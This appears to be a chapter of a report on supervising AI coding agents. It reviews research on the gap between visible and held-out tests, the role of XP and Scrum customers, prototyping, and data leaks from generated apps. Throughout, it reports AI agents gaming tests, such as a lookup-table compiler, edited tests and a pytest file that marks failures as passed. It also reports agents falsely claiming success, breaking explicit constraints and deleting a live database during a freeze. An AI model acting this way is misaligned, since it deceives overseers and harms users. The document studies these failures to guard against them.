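The researchers ran Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, about 2,000 times in total. An outer program called the agent repeatedly and decided which version it should work on next. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their results on held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out results under all three outer programs they tried. More capable models tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

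The gap was wider for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, size was a poor predictor for any single run, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests for single features.

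More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and held-out test scores. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and for Codex and Claude Code it started smaller and rose in later steps. The worst gaps persisted and often widened. A wider gap makes the visible tests a less reliable guide, but it doesn't necessarily mean a worse program. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero. If a program improves from passing 50% of the visible tests and 40% of the held-out ones to passing 100% and 70%, its gap triples from 10 points to 30.

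An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, measured the effect of further steps more directly. Agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score was each program's speed on its own, and the held-out score was the speed of training a whole AI model that used it. The share of tasks in which only the visible score improved rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Part of that rise could occur even if agents became no more likely to game the score, since after 10 steps an agent may not yet have improved the visible score at all. But the extra 90 steps did not turn most of the apparent improvements into real ones.

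### A lookup table and a disjointed database

The most extreme case in *SpecBench* came from a task to write a C compiler. Codex was working under AIDE, an outer program that keeps a tree of versions and usually continues from the one with the highest visible score. Codex had at one point written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but it later ran the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler already on the machine, and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and produced the stored answer.

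| Version | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real C compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

AIDE chose the lookup table because it scored 97 on the visible tests, while a real compiler that the search had already found scored 53. The selection rule discarded the compiler even though it could compile new code. More steps under the same rule would probably not have brought it back, since it would first have had to outscore the table on the visible tests. A user could have exposed the table by compiling one short program that was not among those tests.

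The database failed less obviously. Agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and each piece passed its own test. But the grouping code could not find columns from a joined table, so a query that joined employees with departments and grouped the result by department failed. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate cheating. When they classified a range of programs by hand, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and failures to combine features were much more common.

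The gap therefore probably doesn't measure only gaming, as the researchers' definition implies it does. Combining features is harder than building them separately, and an honest programmer who ran out of time might leave a gap too. The study has no human comparison to show how large that gap would be. The database still counts as specification gaming if the definition ignores intent, because it passes the tests but doesn't do what the user needs. But a better test is the remedy only if the agent can build the right thing and has no reason to do so. If it can't, it needs help or an easier task.

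Zhao and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent apparently could make the features work together once a test required it. But that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, because the agent struggled to pass more tests with conflicting requirements for the same code. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed, which suggests that those combinations were too difficult for the agents.

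### A compiler whose author kept adding tests

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler from outside their experiment, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under what they call "continuous human supervision". It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for agents working alone under AIDE on the same task was 55 points.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that 16 agents worked "without active human intervention" for two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. He watched for their mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them, rather than directing their coding. When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting such changes. When the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, he used GCC to compile a random selection of the kernel's files and Claude's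 compiler to compile the rest, so that a failure helped identify the files responsible.

Most of Carlini's rounds therefore brought new information, and the resulting compiler could build Linux and run the game Doom. This is encouraging for the fourth premise, but the comparison with the 55-point median is not a fair test of his method. His agents had far more time and money than those in *SpecBench*. Also, 150 of the 299 held-out tests were not really held out for Claude's compiler, because they came from the GCC torture test suite, a large public collection that had guided its development.

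Nearly the whole gap in score came from 61 failed tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs. Claude's compiler accepted a program that passed three numbers to a function defined for two, and another that declared the same variable twice. The torture suite checks only whether valid programs work, so further rounds against it would never have exposed this omission. Similarly, if every invented patient in the clinic's tests had a valid phone number, the tests would not reveal mistakes in handling invalid ones.

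### Asking the agent to try again

Independent attempts are a simplified case, because a coding agent usually sees why its last attempt failed. That feedback can help it find a correct solution or a way around the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured both effects by altering the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written request. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the request implied 2. The researchers told agents to follow the request and to stop if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by cheating, such as by editing the test or creating an object that compared as equal to any text.

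When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average pass rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on impossible tasks rose from 33% to 38%. The three-point gain may include some cheating, since Zhong and colleagues also found cheats among the passing runs on ordinary tasks. Repeated feedback did a little good and at least as much harm, though the impossible tasks exaggerate the harm because honest work could never pass them.

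Letting agents end the task by asking for human help made a bigger difference. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered performance on ordinary tasks, because agents lost useful feedback. These models are from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The reason for letting agents ask for help still holds, because an agent that must keep submitting until a wrong test passes has no honest way to finish.

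Another option is to ask the agent to criticise its own work. In their earlier study, Zhao and colleagues periodically showed agents the history of their work and asked whether they were exploiting the visible score. On the graphics-chip tasks, doing this after 15% of steps reduced the hacking rate from 78.5% to 61.5%. Doing it after 10% or 20% of steps did not help, so chance may explain much of the improvement. On scheduling and packing problems, asking for a review after every apparent improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

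An experiment with essays suggests why self-criticism can fail. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise college application essays over five rounds, acting as both author and judge. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays had become slightly worse by the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only area in which both sets of scores rose steadily.

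When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 saw one essay at a time, without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation was not simply due to poor judging. The inflation was also much smaller when the author and judge saw different amounts of the history. GPT-4 had a milder version of the problem, and later models may have an even milder one. Still, a manager who wants a second opinion from an AI would do well to give the reviewer the request and the program without the conversation that produced them.

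### How one fake affects later work

In long projects, agents read and copy what earlier agents wrote. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models to cheat pytest, a common testing tool. One model learned to add a settings file that made pytest report failed tests as passed. The researchers then gave other agents ten of that model's passing programs as examples and asked them to solve different tasks.

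The table shows how often the other agents produced a confirmed hack. The right-hand column covers only tasks where the agent's first program failed and the agent then received error messages.

| Agent that saw the examples | Hacked in its initial program | Hacked after error messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
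| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |

GPT-5.5 almost never copied the trick in its initial program, but used it in about a quarter of the cases where an honest attempt had failed. The columns describe different sets of tasks, which is probably why Claude Opus 4.7 appears to improve. Most of its hacks had already passed, leaving few failures to study. Some of the right-hand figures also varied considerably between repetitions. Still, checking only the initial programs would have suggested that GPT-5.5 almost never used the trick.

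Hu and colleagues also worked out when a hack should spread along a chain of agents, each learning from the last one's passing programs. Suppose a small share *x* of those programs are hacks. An agent that sees *k* examples has a chance of about *kx* of seeing one hack among them, and it then copies the hack with probability *θ*. If it solves tasks honestly with probability *u*, the share of hacks among its own passing programs is about

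*Rx*, where *R* = *kθ*/*u*.

Hacks become more common if *R* is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, *R* is 0.625 for an agent that solves 80% of its tasks and 2 for one that solves 25%. Honest successes dilute the hacks on easy tasks but are too rare to do so on hard ones. The experimental results broadly matched this. Across the full set of tasks, hacks usually became rarer along the chain, but on hard tasks some persisted or spread after the original cheat had left. In one chain, the code comments justifying the hack also became more persuasive.

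These experiments began with models already trained to cheat, so they do not show how often such a chain would start in ordinary work. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied models without such training as they played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. A hidden file contained the solution. Models often needed several games to find it, but after opening it once they almost always did so again. This may be partly because they now knew where the file was. The task was also a word game, but an agent that keeps notes between coding sessions could carry a shortcut forward in much the same way.

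A fake can also cause damage when nobody copies it, because honest work may depend on it. The clinic has already used its false log for a monthly count and for charging patients who miss appointments. The manager then asks for a list of patients who did not get a text, so that the receptionists can phone them. The agent takes the list from the same log, so it is empty every day. The receptionists stop phoning, and patients who used to get a call now get no reminder.

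By this stage, the tests for the count, the charges and the phone list all require "sent" lines in the log. If an agent corrects the log before the texts themselves work, all three tests fail. An agent told to make every test pass could most easily do so by putting the false lines back.

A request for a way to cancel by replying to the text would have exposed the problem, because the manager would have found a week without a single reply suspicious. Patients can reply only if they receive the texts, but the phone list relies on the program's own record of them. Later increments can therefore test earlier ones, but only if they depend on the real result of the earlier work. Similarly, the user's first query combining a join with grouping would have revealed the fault in the SQL database.

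Agents do not reliably find such problems themselves. *FeatureArc* (2026), another benchmark with staged requirements, treats finding one's own earlier errors as a separate level of ability, above extending a feature while a user reports the failures. In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), agents worked through 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, building each step on their own earlier code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed every step in 18.5% of runs, and 38 of the tasks were not solved by any model. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking only what they themselves expected.

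The low success rate could have occurred even if errors did not accumulate. The tasks average about eight steps, and an agent with an independent 82% chance of passing each step would pass all eight about as often. But the false reports matter here, because a principal who believes one will ask for the next increment.

### What a correcting round needs

A useful check is one that the work could not have been tailored to. Zeng and colleagues looked for ways to cheat their own tests and found that a program could appear to run an encryption function 194 times faster by storing its answers to repeated inputs. Their honest reference solution was 38 times faster. They now change the inputs slightly on every timed run, so stored answers are useless. The same precaution would have defeated the lookup-table compiler, and it works even if nobody suspects a particular trick.

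Selection can even reduce gaming when it uses such a check. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the company behind *SpecBench*, describes a system that repeatedly rewrote an AI research agent over eight days. Each version worked towards visible scores, but the system kept a new version only if it did better on held-out scores that the agent never saw while working. On a separate set of 38 cases, the number in which the agent hacked fell from 21 (55%) to 12 (32%). An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years hacked in 39%.

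That is a small sample, and the researchers could not tell which of the seven accepted rewrites was responsible. One change in the final version reminded the agent that hidden data would decide its score, which might make any agent more careful. Even so, the loop went through about a hundred versions without the increase in gaming that a fixed visible check can produce, so more rounds are not harmful in themselves.

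Reviewers can also help if they judge the work instead of its test result. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, separate AI reviewers blocked most of the hacks, but most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the program had passed its tests. The reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions, so a strict reviewer causes extra rework.

When a round exposes a fake, the agent also needs sound work to return to. When Hu and colleagues asked an agent to combine several agents' programs, hacks almost never reached the final version if a legitimate program had also passed, but they survived more often when a hack was the only program that passed. AIDE had a real compiler available and abandoned it for a higher score. The clinic's manager should keep earlier versions, including ones that failed their tests, because a program that sends four of the seven texts is a better starting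 point than one that only writes "sent" seven times.

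## Who answers questions and judges each increment

A new round of building can correct a mistake only if someone who knows what the principal wanted looks at the result. The fifth premise of the argument for a loose brief is that someone entitled to judge the work does this in time. At the clinic that person is the manager, who also has to deal with staff, patients and suppliers. Iterative methods put heavy demands on people in this position long before coding agents existed, and researchers have interviewed some of them.

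### The on-site customer

Extreme Programming (XP), which Kent Beck described in 2000, relies on an "on-site customer" where older methods relied on a requirements document. The customer sits with the programmers, writes short descriptions of the features the business needs (user stories) and answers questions as they arise. The customer also sets the acceptance tests and decides whether each feature passes. A programmer who wonders whether patients with cancelled appointments should get a text can ask across the room and resume work a minute later.

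Beck developed much of XP on C3, a payroll project at Chrysler that he joined in 1996. The system began paying about 10,000 employees in 1997. Some months later its customer representative left, reportedly exhausted, and Chrysler never found anyone who could fully take over the role. Beck later said the new customers also asked for improvements to the part already running, while the managers evaluating the project wanted to shut down the next old payroll system. The programmers could still get answers to their questions, but from people who no longer spoke for those managers. Chrysler cancelled C3 in February 2000. It is unclear from this one project how much the change of customer contributed to the cancellation.

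Later field research found the same strain on other projects. For *XP Customer Practices* (2009), Martin, Biddle and Noble interviewed 66 people on 11 XP projects and watched teams at work. According to Martin's thesis, *The Role of Customers in Extreme Programming Projects*, teams agreed that an on-site customer was a drastic improvement on working from documents. But the customers were constantly under pressure and worked long hours, and Martin concluded that the arrangement appeared unsustainable.

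One reason is that the job involved more than its description suggested. Martin, Biddle and Noble found in *The XP Customer Role in Practice* that customers also had to deal with funders, clients and end users while keeping the trust of both the programmers and the wider business. Their 2006 paper, *Programmers are from Mars, Customers are from Venus*, reports that customers who try to handle every contact with the organisation's existing technical systems "quickly become overloaded". Their 2009 paper, *The XP customer team*, found that in practice there was always a team, although many readers of the early XP books had pictured a single customer. The team's members included a "Political Advisor" and an acceptance tester.

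At a company that the researchers call SwiftCorp, the programmers were frustrated by a customer whose stories lacked detail and sometimes didn't fill an iteration. One programmer offered to write the stories, expecting it to be easy, but he had to track down people around the business and get them to explain what they wanted. The team's coach said the experience humbled the programmer. The customer had been slow because other people held the answers, so programming faster would only have made the team run out of stories sooner.

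OwlCorp handled the load better by assigning two end users to the project full time. They discussed practically every decision with each other before answering the programmers. One of them thought being the only business person among 10 or 15 technical people would have been too hard. The clinic's manager is in roughly that position when several agents are working, except that the agents keep working through the evening.

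### What a stand-in loses

Scrum gives the job to a product owner. The Scrum Guide, the method's official description, says the product owner is one person, not a committee, but may represent many people's wishes. The clinic's manager could be both the product owner and the principal. In a larger organisation, the product owner is often an employee who represents customers but is not a customer.

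Such a proxy may lack first-hand knowledge. At EagleCorp, where a product manager acted as the customer, a programmer complained to Martin and colleagues that "we don't see how people would use it". The researchers heard similar comments in other projects with a product manager or business analyst in the role, but not at OwlCorp. Even at RavenCorp, which had a real user in the room full time, the programmers didn't understand what the users were trying to accomplish.

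A proxy may also lack the authority to decide. A receptionist can tell the agent that patients dislike a message, but can't decide whether the clinic will charge for missed appointments. The Scrum Guide says that the whole organisation must respect the product owner's decisions, and C3 shows what can happen when the people giving instructions and the people judging the project want different things. If a proxy has to refer each decision to someone else, a question that could be answered in ten seconds can take a week, and by then the agent will probably have built on a guess.

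Finally, a proxy often does not bear the consequences of what they approve, which makes it easier to approve something after a quick look. For example, a consultant who approves a program that texts people at three in the morning will not be the one answering the clinic's phones when they call to complain.

Some teams have no customer who is properly involved. For a study published in 2011, Rashina Hoda, James Noble and Stuart Marshall interviewed 30 agile practitioners from 16 organisations in New Zealand and India. Lack of customer involvement was one of the biggest problems their teams faced. Some customers were sceptical of agile methods, lived far away or would not commit the time. Teams coped partly by appointing someone from their own side to stand in for the customer. This kept the work moving, but the team was then judging its own guesses about what the customer wanted.

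### Twelve increments and two hours

Suppose the clinic's agent delivers twelve increments a day and the manager needs 45 minutes to judge each one properly. Judging all twelve would take nine hours. If the manager has only two hours a day for this, then by the end of a five-day week the agent has built 60 increments and the manager has judged 13. Some of the 47 unjudged increments depend on one another.

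Larger batches help a little. If 15 of the 45 minutes are spent opening the program, recalling the request and setting up invented patients, the manager saves time by doing this once for several increments. Four batches of three would take seven hours and a single batch of twelve would take six and a quarter, but the manager has only two hours. A big batch also delays the first review, so a mistake in the first increment may spread to the other eleven.

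The manager could instead judge a sample. Two increments chosen at random would take an hour and a half. If six of the twelve have serious faults, the chance of finding at least one of them is 77%, so sampling is a decent way to detect an agent that is generally careless. If only one is faulty, the chance is 17%. It would be more sensible to choose the increments that contact patients or charge them money, but harmless-looking work can matter too. The monthly count of reminders made the false log look like a working service, and few managers would think to inspect it.

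The remaining option is to slow the agent down. With a limit of two increments a day, the manager can judge both and still have half an hour for questions. The twelve increments then take six working days instead of one, which may still be much faster than a human programmer. Martin and colleagues describe a similar pause on an XP project, where the customers didn't know what the third release should contain, so the programmers spent a whole iteration on maintenance and research while the customers worked it out. The researchers call this a "Programmer Holiday". An idle agent costs far less than an idle programmer, and it can spend the time testing its work or listing the choices it made.

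To keep up with all twelve increments in two hours, the manager would have to judge each in ten minutes. That is plausible for the work Peter Steinberger does with loose briefs, where most of what matters is on the screen, but much less plausible for a rule about who gets a reminder, because a mistake may affect only one patient in fifty. The queues of more than 2,000 proposed changes at OpenClaw and Bun suggest that even experienced software teams can fall behind.

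### What developers caught in 20,574 sessions

Tang and colleagues' study of how agents fail their users provides the best evidence of what people find when they do look at an agent's work. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. An AI model searched the logs for places where a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work, and a second pass removed findings that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

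The table shows the most common complaints, separately for code-editor agents and command-line agents. The columns add up to more than 100% because an episode could fall into several groups.

| What the agent did | All | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
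| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | 12% | 8% |

The first row is evidence that a better brief does not remove the need for review. These developers had stated the constraint and the agent broke it anyway, for instance by marking tasks as finished without the approval it was told to get. Underspecified requests caused many of the misreadings, but the researchers traced only 15% of all episodes to them. Their labels for causes matched the experts' in 72% of a sample, so the 15% is approximate. Even if the true share were twice as large, most episodes would have had some other cause.

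Agents improved over the period, with less misalignment per user message, but broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of the misalignment that remained. Running the program often exposes faulty code, but a false report is harder to catch because it leads the principal to believe there is no need to check.

Only 9% of episodes in the logs show a resolution, usually after the developer pushed back. The others are not necessarily failures, because developers who get what they want tend to move on to the next request without saying so.

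The greater limitation for the fifth premise is that the data omit failures that people fixed without comment or never noticed. A manager who judged only three of twelve increments would therefore leave a log with fewer recorded failures than one who judged them all. Tang and colleagues also cite an analysis of about 6,000 command-line sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final version. Ordinary revision probably accounts for some of the lost code, but corrections that nobody put into words could account for a lot of it.

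The developers in the sample had also chosen to publish their logs, and many were early adopters. They may have watched their agents more closely than a clinic's manager would.

### Automated judges

An automated judge could take over part of the checking. It is best suited to finding broken constraints, because that requires only the written rule and the work. For example, a second agent needs no information about the manager's taste to check that the clinic sends no texts before nine in the morning. If such checks cut the manager's share of the work to ten minutes per increment, all twelve increments would take the manager two hours.

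Judging the work is harder to delegate, partly because models tend to favour their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. A manager therefore can't count on a more capable model to judge its own work more fairly.

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it, and somebody would still have had to find and fix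 each mistake.

In one of those mistakes, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up could have believed it. The error is obvious to someone who asks why so many answers are missing, and a principal with first-hand knowledge tends to ask that kind of question.

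In November, Epoch published results for six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Doing a task and judging it are different skills, but these results give the manager little reason to let even a leading model approve work alone.

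The test reflects one organisation's tasks and standards, and the results were better on clearly defined tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. The manager could do the same with any kind of increment that has passed human judgment many times in a row, and spend the two hours on the rest.

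### Questions a principal can answer

The principal also has to answer the agent's questions within the same two hours. If the agent asks five questions per increment and each takes two minutes, twelve increments use up all the time before the principal has judged anything. Even three questions per increment would take 72 minutes, so it matters a good deal which questions the agent asks.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with 500 real bug reports. They removed some of the information from each report and used a model to generate questions about what was missing before a coding agent began work. GPT-5 simulated the user and had access to the complete report. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the requested information was in the complete report but not in the shortened one.

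Answerable questions tended to be about behaviour that a user can observe, at a suitable level of technical detail. A user can say what web address appears in an error message, but not which part of the internal error handling failed. The clinic's manager could not say whether the program should "retry failed jobs idempotently", but could give a useful answer if the agent asked whether, after a crash, it is worse to text some patients twice or to miss a few of them.

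Asking more questions often stopped helping, and sometimes made the results worse, because the answers added irrelevant material. The researchers trained a small model to ask only questions that were both relevant and answerable. It averaged 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5, and the coding agent solved about as many tasks with either model asking the questions. Error messages and other specifics of the failure were most strongly associated with success, although the estimates for different kinds of information overlapped.

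A question can be easy to answer and still be a waste of time. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller and nothing about which flight to book. Asking when the traveller has to arrive could settle it. They define the value of a question as

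value = expected result after asking − expected result without asking,

where the result can include a charge for the user's time. To estimate it, they ran the same agent repeatedly from the same point, with and without the question. An agent trained this way had the highest average score in all ten of their test settings. It was a small model working on benchmark tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much time the method would save a busy manager.

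An answer about the goal can lose most of its value by the middle of a run, so the agent should ask its few good questions at the start, when the manager can answer them in one sitting.

### An AI in the principal's place

Another AI could answer the questions by reading the clinic's emails, policies and past decisions, and it could reply in seconds at any hour. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment shows that this can work when the answer already exists in writing, because their simulated user had the complete report. The coding agent solved 23.7% of a sample of the shortened reports without clarification, and 43.8% when it had the complete versions. It solved 36.8% of the related set of 500 when it had answers to the trained model's questions.

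But if the answer is in the clinic's files, the coding agent could have looked it up itself. The stand-in helps only if it can access records that the agent can't, or is better at searching the files. When the files don't contain the answer, the stand-in has to guess, just as the agent would have. The agent receives this guess as an answer from the "customer", so it has less reason to mark it as uncertain, and the manager may never hear that the question came up.

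An AI stand-in has the same weaknesses as a human proxy, but to a greater degree. It has never watched a patient use the service, and patients won't call it with complaints. The manager can simply delegate small decisions to it, such as the wording of an error message. For larger ones, it could quote the record that supports each answer and pass the question to the manager if it finds no such record. The coding agent could meanwhile work on an increment that doesn't depend on the reply.

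## Throwaway prototypes and their promotion to production

The argument for a loose brief has as its last premise that someone will find and correct the faults before anything irreversible happens. The clinic's manager can ensure this by starting with a program that nobody will use for real work. It could hold ten invented patients and show its text messages on the screen without sending them.

In *Specify First or Build First?*, Kwan and Berry distinguish two kinds of prototype. A team builds a throwaway prototype to find out what people want, and discards it once the requirements have settled. An evolutionary prototype becomes the base of the production system. The two can look identical at first, but the builders of a throwaway can skip anything that doesn't help people judge it, which causes problems if someone later puts it into production.

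### What a prototype shows and what it hides

Even people who struggle to describe what they want can usually point out what is wrong with a prototype. Suppose the manager looks at the prototype's list for tomorrow and sees that a mother with three children booked would get three nearly identical texts. The manager had never thought about families, but notices the problem within seconds.

This can work with very little software behind the screen. *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years* (Brooks, 1995) describes interfaces with no real function and "Wizard-of-Oz" tests, in which a hidden person plays the part of the system. A receptionist could answer invented patients' replies by hand, and the manager would learn which replies are awkward to handle before anyone automated the answers.

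Brooks borrows David Harel's definition of a prototype as a version that reflects only the decisions made in working out the concept, and not those "driven by implementation concerns". Because a prototype leaves those out, it hides some problems. A trial with ten patients won't show whether the program slows down at 500. A manager who is the only user won't notice that anyone with the web address can open the patient list. Invented data leaves out the rare cases its inventor didn't think of. To look for some of these problems, a team can build a different kind of trial version, such as the "vertical slice" Brooks describes, in which the team builds a few functions in full to find out early whether they run fast enough.

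### Brooks's advice and his revision of it

Twenty years earlier, in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks had given the best-known advice on the subject, "plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow". Royce had already told teams to "do it twice". Brooks compared software with chemical engineering, where a company that wants to desalt two million gallons of water a day first builds a pilot plant for 10,000. Software teams skipped this step, and their schedules required them to deliver the first system they built. It was usually too slow, too big or too awkward to use, so they had to redesign it. They could only choose whether to plan to throw the first system away or promise it to customers. Delivering it gained them time, but it made users miserable, distracted the builders from the redesign and gave the product a bad reputation that was hard to overcome.

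In 1995 Brooks called this advice wrong, "not because it is too radical, but because it is too simplistic". He had assumed that a team builds a whole system in one pass and lets users try it at the end, so the team would learn of its mistakes only after building everything. He now preferred to grow the product, starting with a skeleton that runs but does nothing and adding one function at a time, so that users always have a working system to try.

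Fast agents weaken the objection that made Brooks change his mind. If an agent can write a complete small program in an hour, discarding it wastes only an hour, and users can see it the same morning. For a large system, his revised advice still looks better, because problems caused by size appear only as the system grows.

### Seven student teams

In 1984 Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt published an experiment in which seven teams of graduate students built the same program, an interactive tool for estimating software costs. Four teams had to write a requirements specification by the third week and a design by the sixth. The other three demonstrated a prototype in the fifth week and wrote neither document. The course leaders rated the finished programs on a scale from 1 to 7. The table draws on Kwan and Berry's account.

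| | Specifying teams | Prototyping teams |
|---|---|---|
| Teams (students) | 4 (11) | 3 (7) |
| Average effort per team | 584 hours | 325 hours |
| Size of program | larger | 40% less code |
| Instructions written per hour | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Functionality and robustness | rated higher | rated lower |
| Ease of use and of learning | rated lower | rated higher |

A prototype shows how easy a program is to use but hides how well it handles errors, and the ratings match this. Teams that prototyped made programs that were easier to use, while teams that wrote specifications made programs that handled errors better. The specifying teams also had more coherent designs and less trouble fitting the parts together.

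The 45% reduction in effort overstates the advantage of prototyping. The specifying teams were larger, and the reduction per student was about 34%. Some of the remaining gap must be the time the specifying teams spent on two compulsory documents. Most of the program was a user interface, which suits prototyping, and seven student teams are too few to support firm conclusions.

The prototyping teams wrote code at about the same speed as the others, so they saved time partly by writing less code. Kwan and Berry report that a specifying team would treat a new feature as "just another sentence in the spec", whereas a prototyping team would include it if there was time. The students had to program whatever they agreed to, but a principal with a coding agent can add a feature as easily as the specifying teams added one to the spec.

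Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), one of whom had helped run the experiment, wrote that most writers agreed on the need for both specifications and prototypes, but few explained how to combine them. Kwan and Berry's survey describes one project that did. Berry wanted a drawing program and had already used prototypes built by earlier students. He asked the next student, Lihua Ou, to write the user's manual first, as the specification. She had planned two months for requirements and four for implementation. The manual went through eleven versions and took nearly five months, but the implementation took only 1.7 months, and she finished on schedule with an additional version for a second operating system. The case involves one developer and one customer, Berry, who also co-wrote the survey. He knew unusually well what he wanted, which the survey attributes to the prototypes.

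### Why the first version gets shipped

Brooks blamed the schedule for the promotion of prototypes to production. When the deadline is near and one version already runs, building a second looks like a delay. Discarding the prototype also seems to waste the money spent on it. That money is gone whichever version the team ships, so the team should compare only the remaining cost of making the prototype fit for use with the cost of a new build. A prototype may also look finished to the person who decides, because the missing parts don't appear on screen. These explanations are plausible, but they rest on experience rather than a count of projects.

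Agents nearly remove the second reason, because few people would regret discarding an hour's work. A manager can ask for three versions and keep one. One might text patients, another might give the receptionists a list of people to phone, and a third might let patients cancel by replying. Comparing them makes it easier to say what matters. But the same agent built all three from the same brief, so they may well share omissions. If none restricts who can open the patient list, the comparison will not reveal the omission.

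Prototypes that look finished have become a bigger problem. A hand-made prototype often had buttons that did nothing, so people knew not to rely on it. A coding agent can produce working buttons, a real database and a tidy design within an hour. In the Chinese article *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* ("AI is mass-producing apps, and also laying mines in bulk"), wiwi (2026) argues that the greatest danger is a product that only looks complete, since login checks and access rules don't show up in a demonstration. Some tools also publish the app for its maker. The head of RedAccess, an Israeli security firm, told reporters that the apps the firm examined were public by default.

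Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), he said he meant it for throwaway prototypes, but the term soon spread well beyond them.

### Generated apps with real people's data

In *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story*, Brunner (2026), a Swiss developer, describes a medical appointment where someone explained that they had made their own patient management system after watching a video about building software with AI. They had imported all their existing patient data and put the system on the internet. widal, in *Vibe Coding doesn't democratize software engineering*, adds that the application was a single HTML file connected to a database without any access control. Within 30 minutes, Brunner could read and change every patient's record. The system could also send recordings of appointments to two AI services, which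 summarised them.

Other cases began more openly as experiments. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder said he had not written a line of its code, left its production database open to everyone. According to wiwi, the database exposed 1.5 million access keys and 35,000 email addresses.

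Two surveys suggest how common such exposure is. RedAccess examined about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made or hosted with tools such as Lovable and Replit. The OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026) says that more than 5,000 apps exposed sensitive data, but eWeek's *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data* says that about 40% of the exposed apps did, which would be roughly 2,000. The platforms disputed the claims. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that one exposed app, from a hospital, contained patient complaints and summaries of patients' conversations with doctors. In November, Ganglani's *Lovable AI Data Leak* (2026) reported that researchers had examined 159,041 Lovable apps and found about 4,000 leaking private data, including passport scans.

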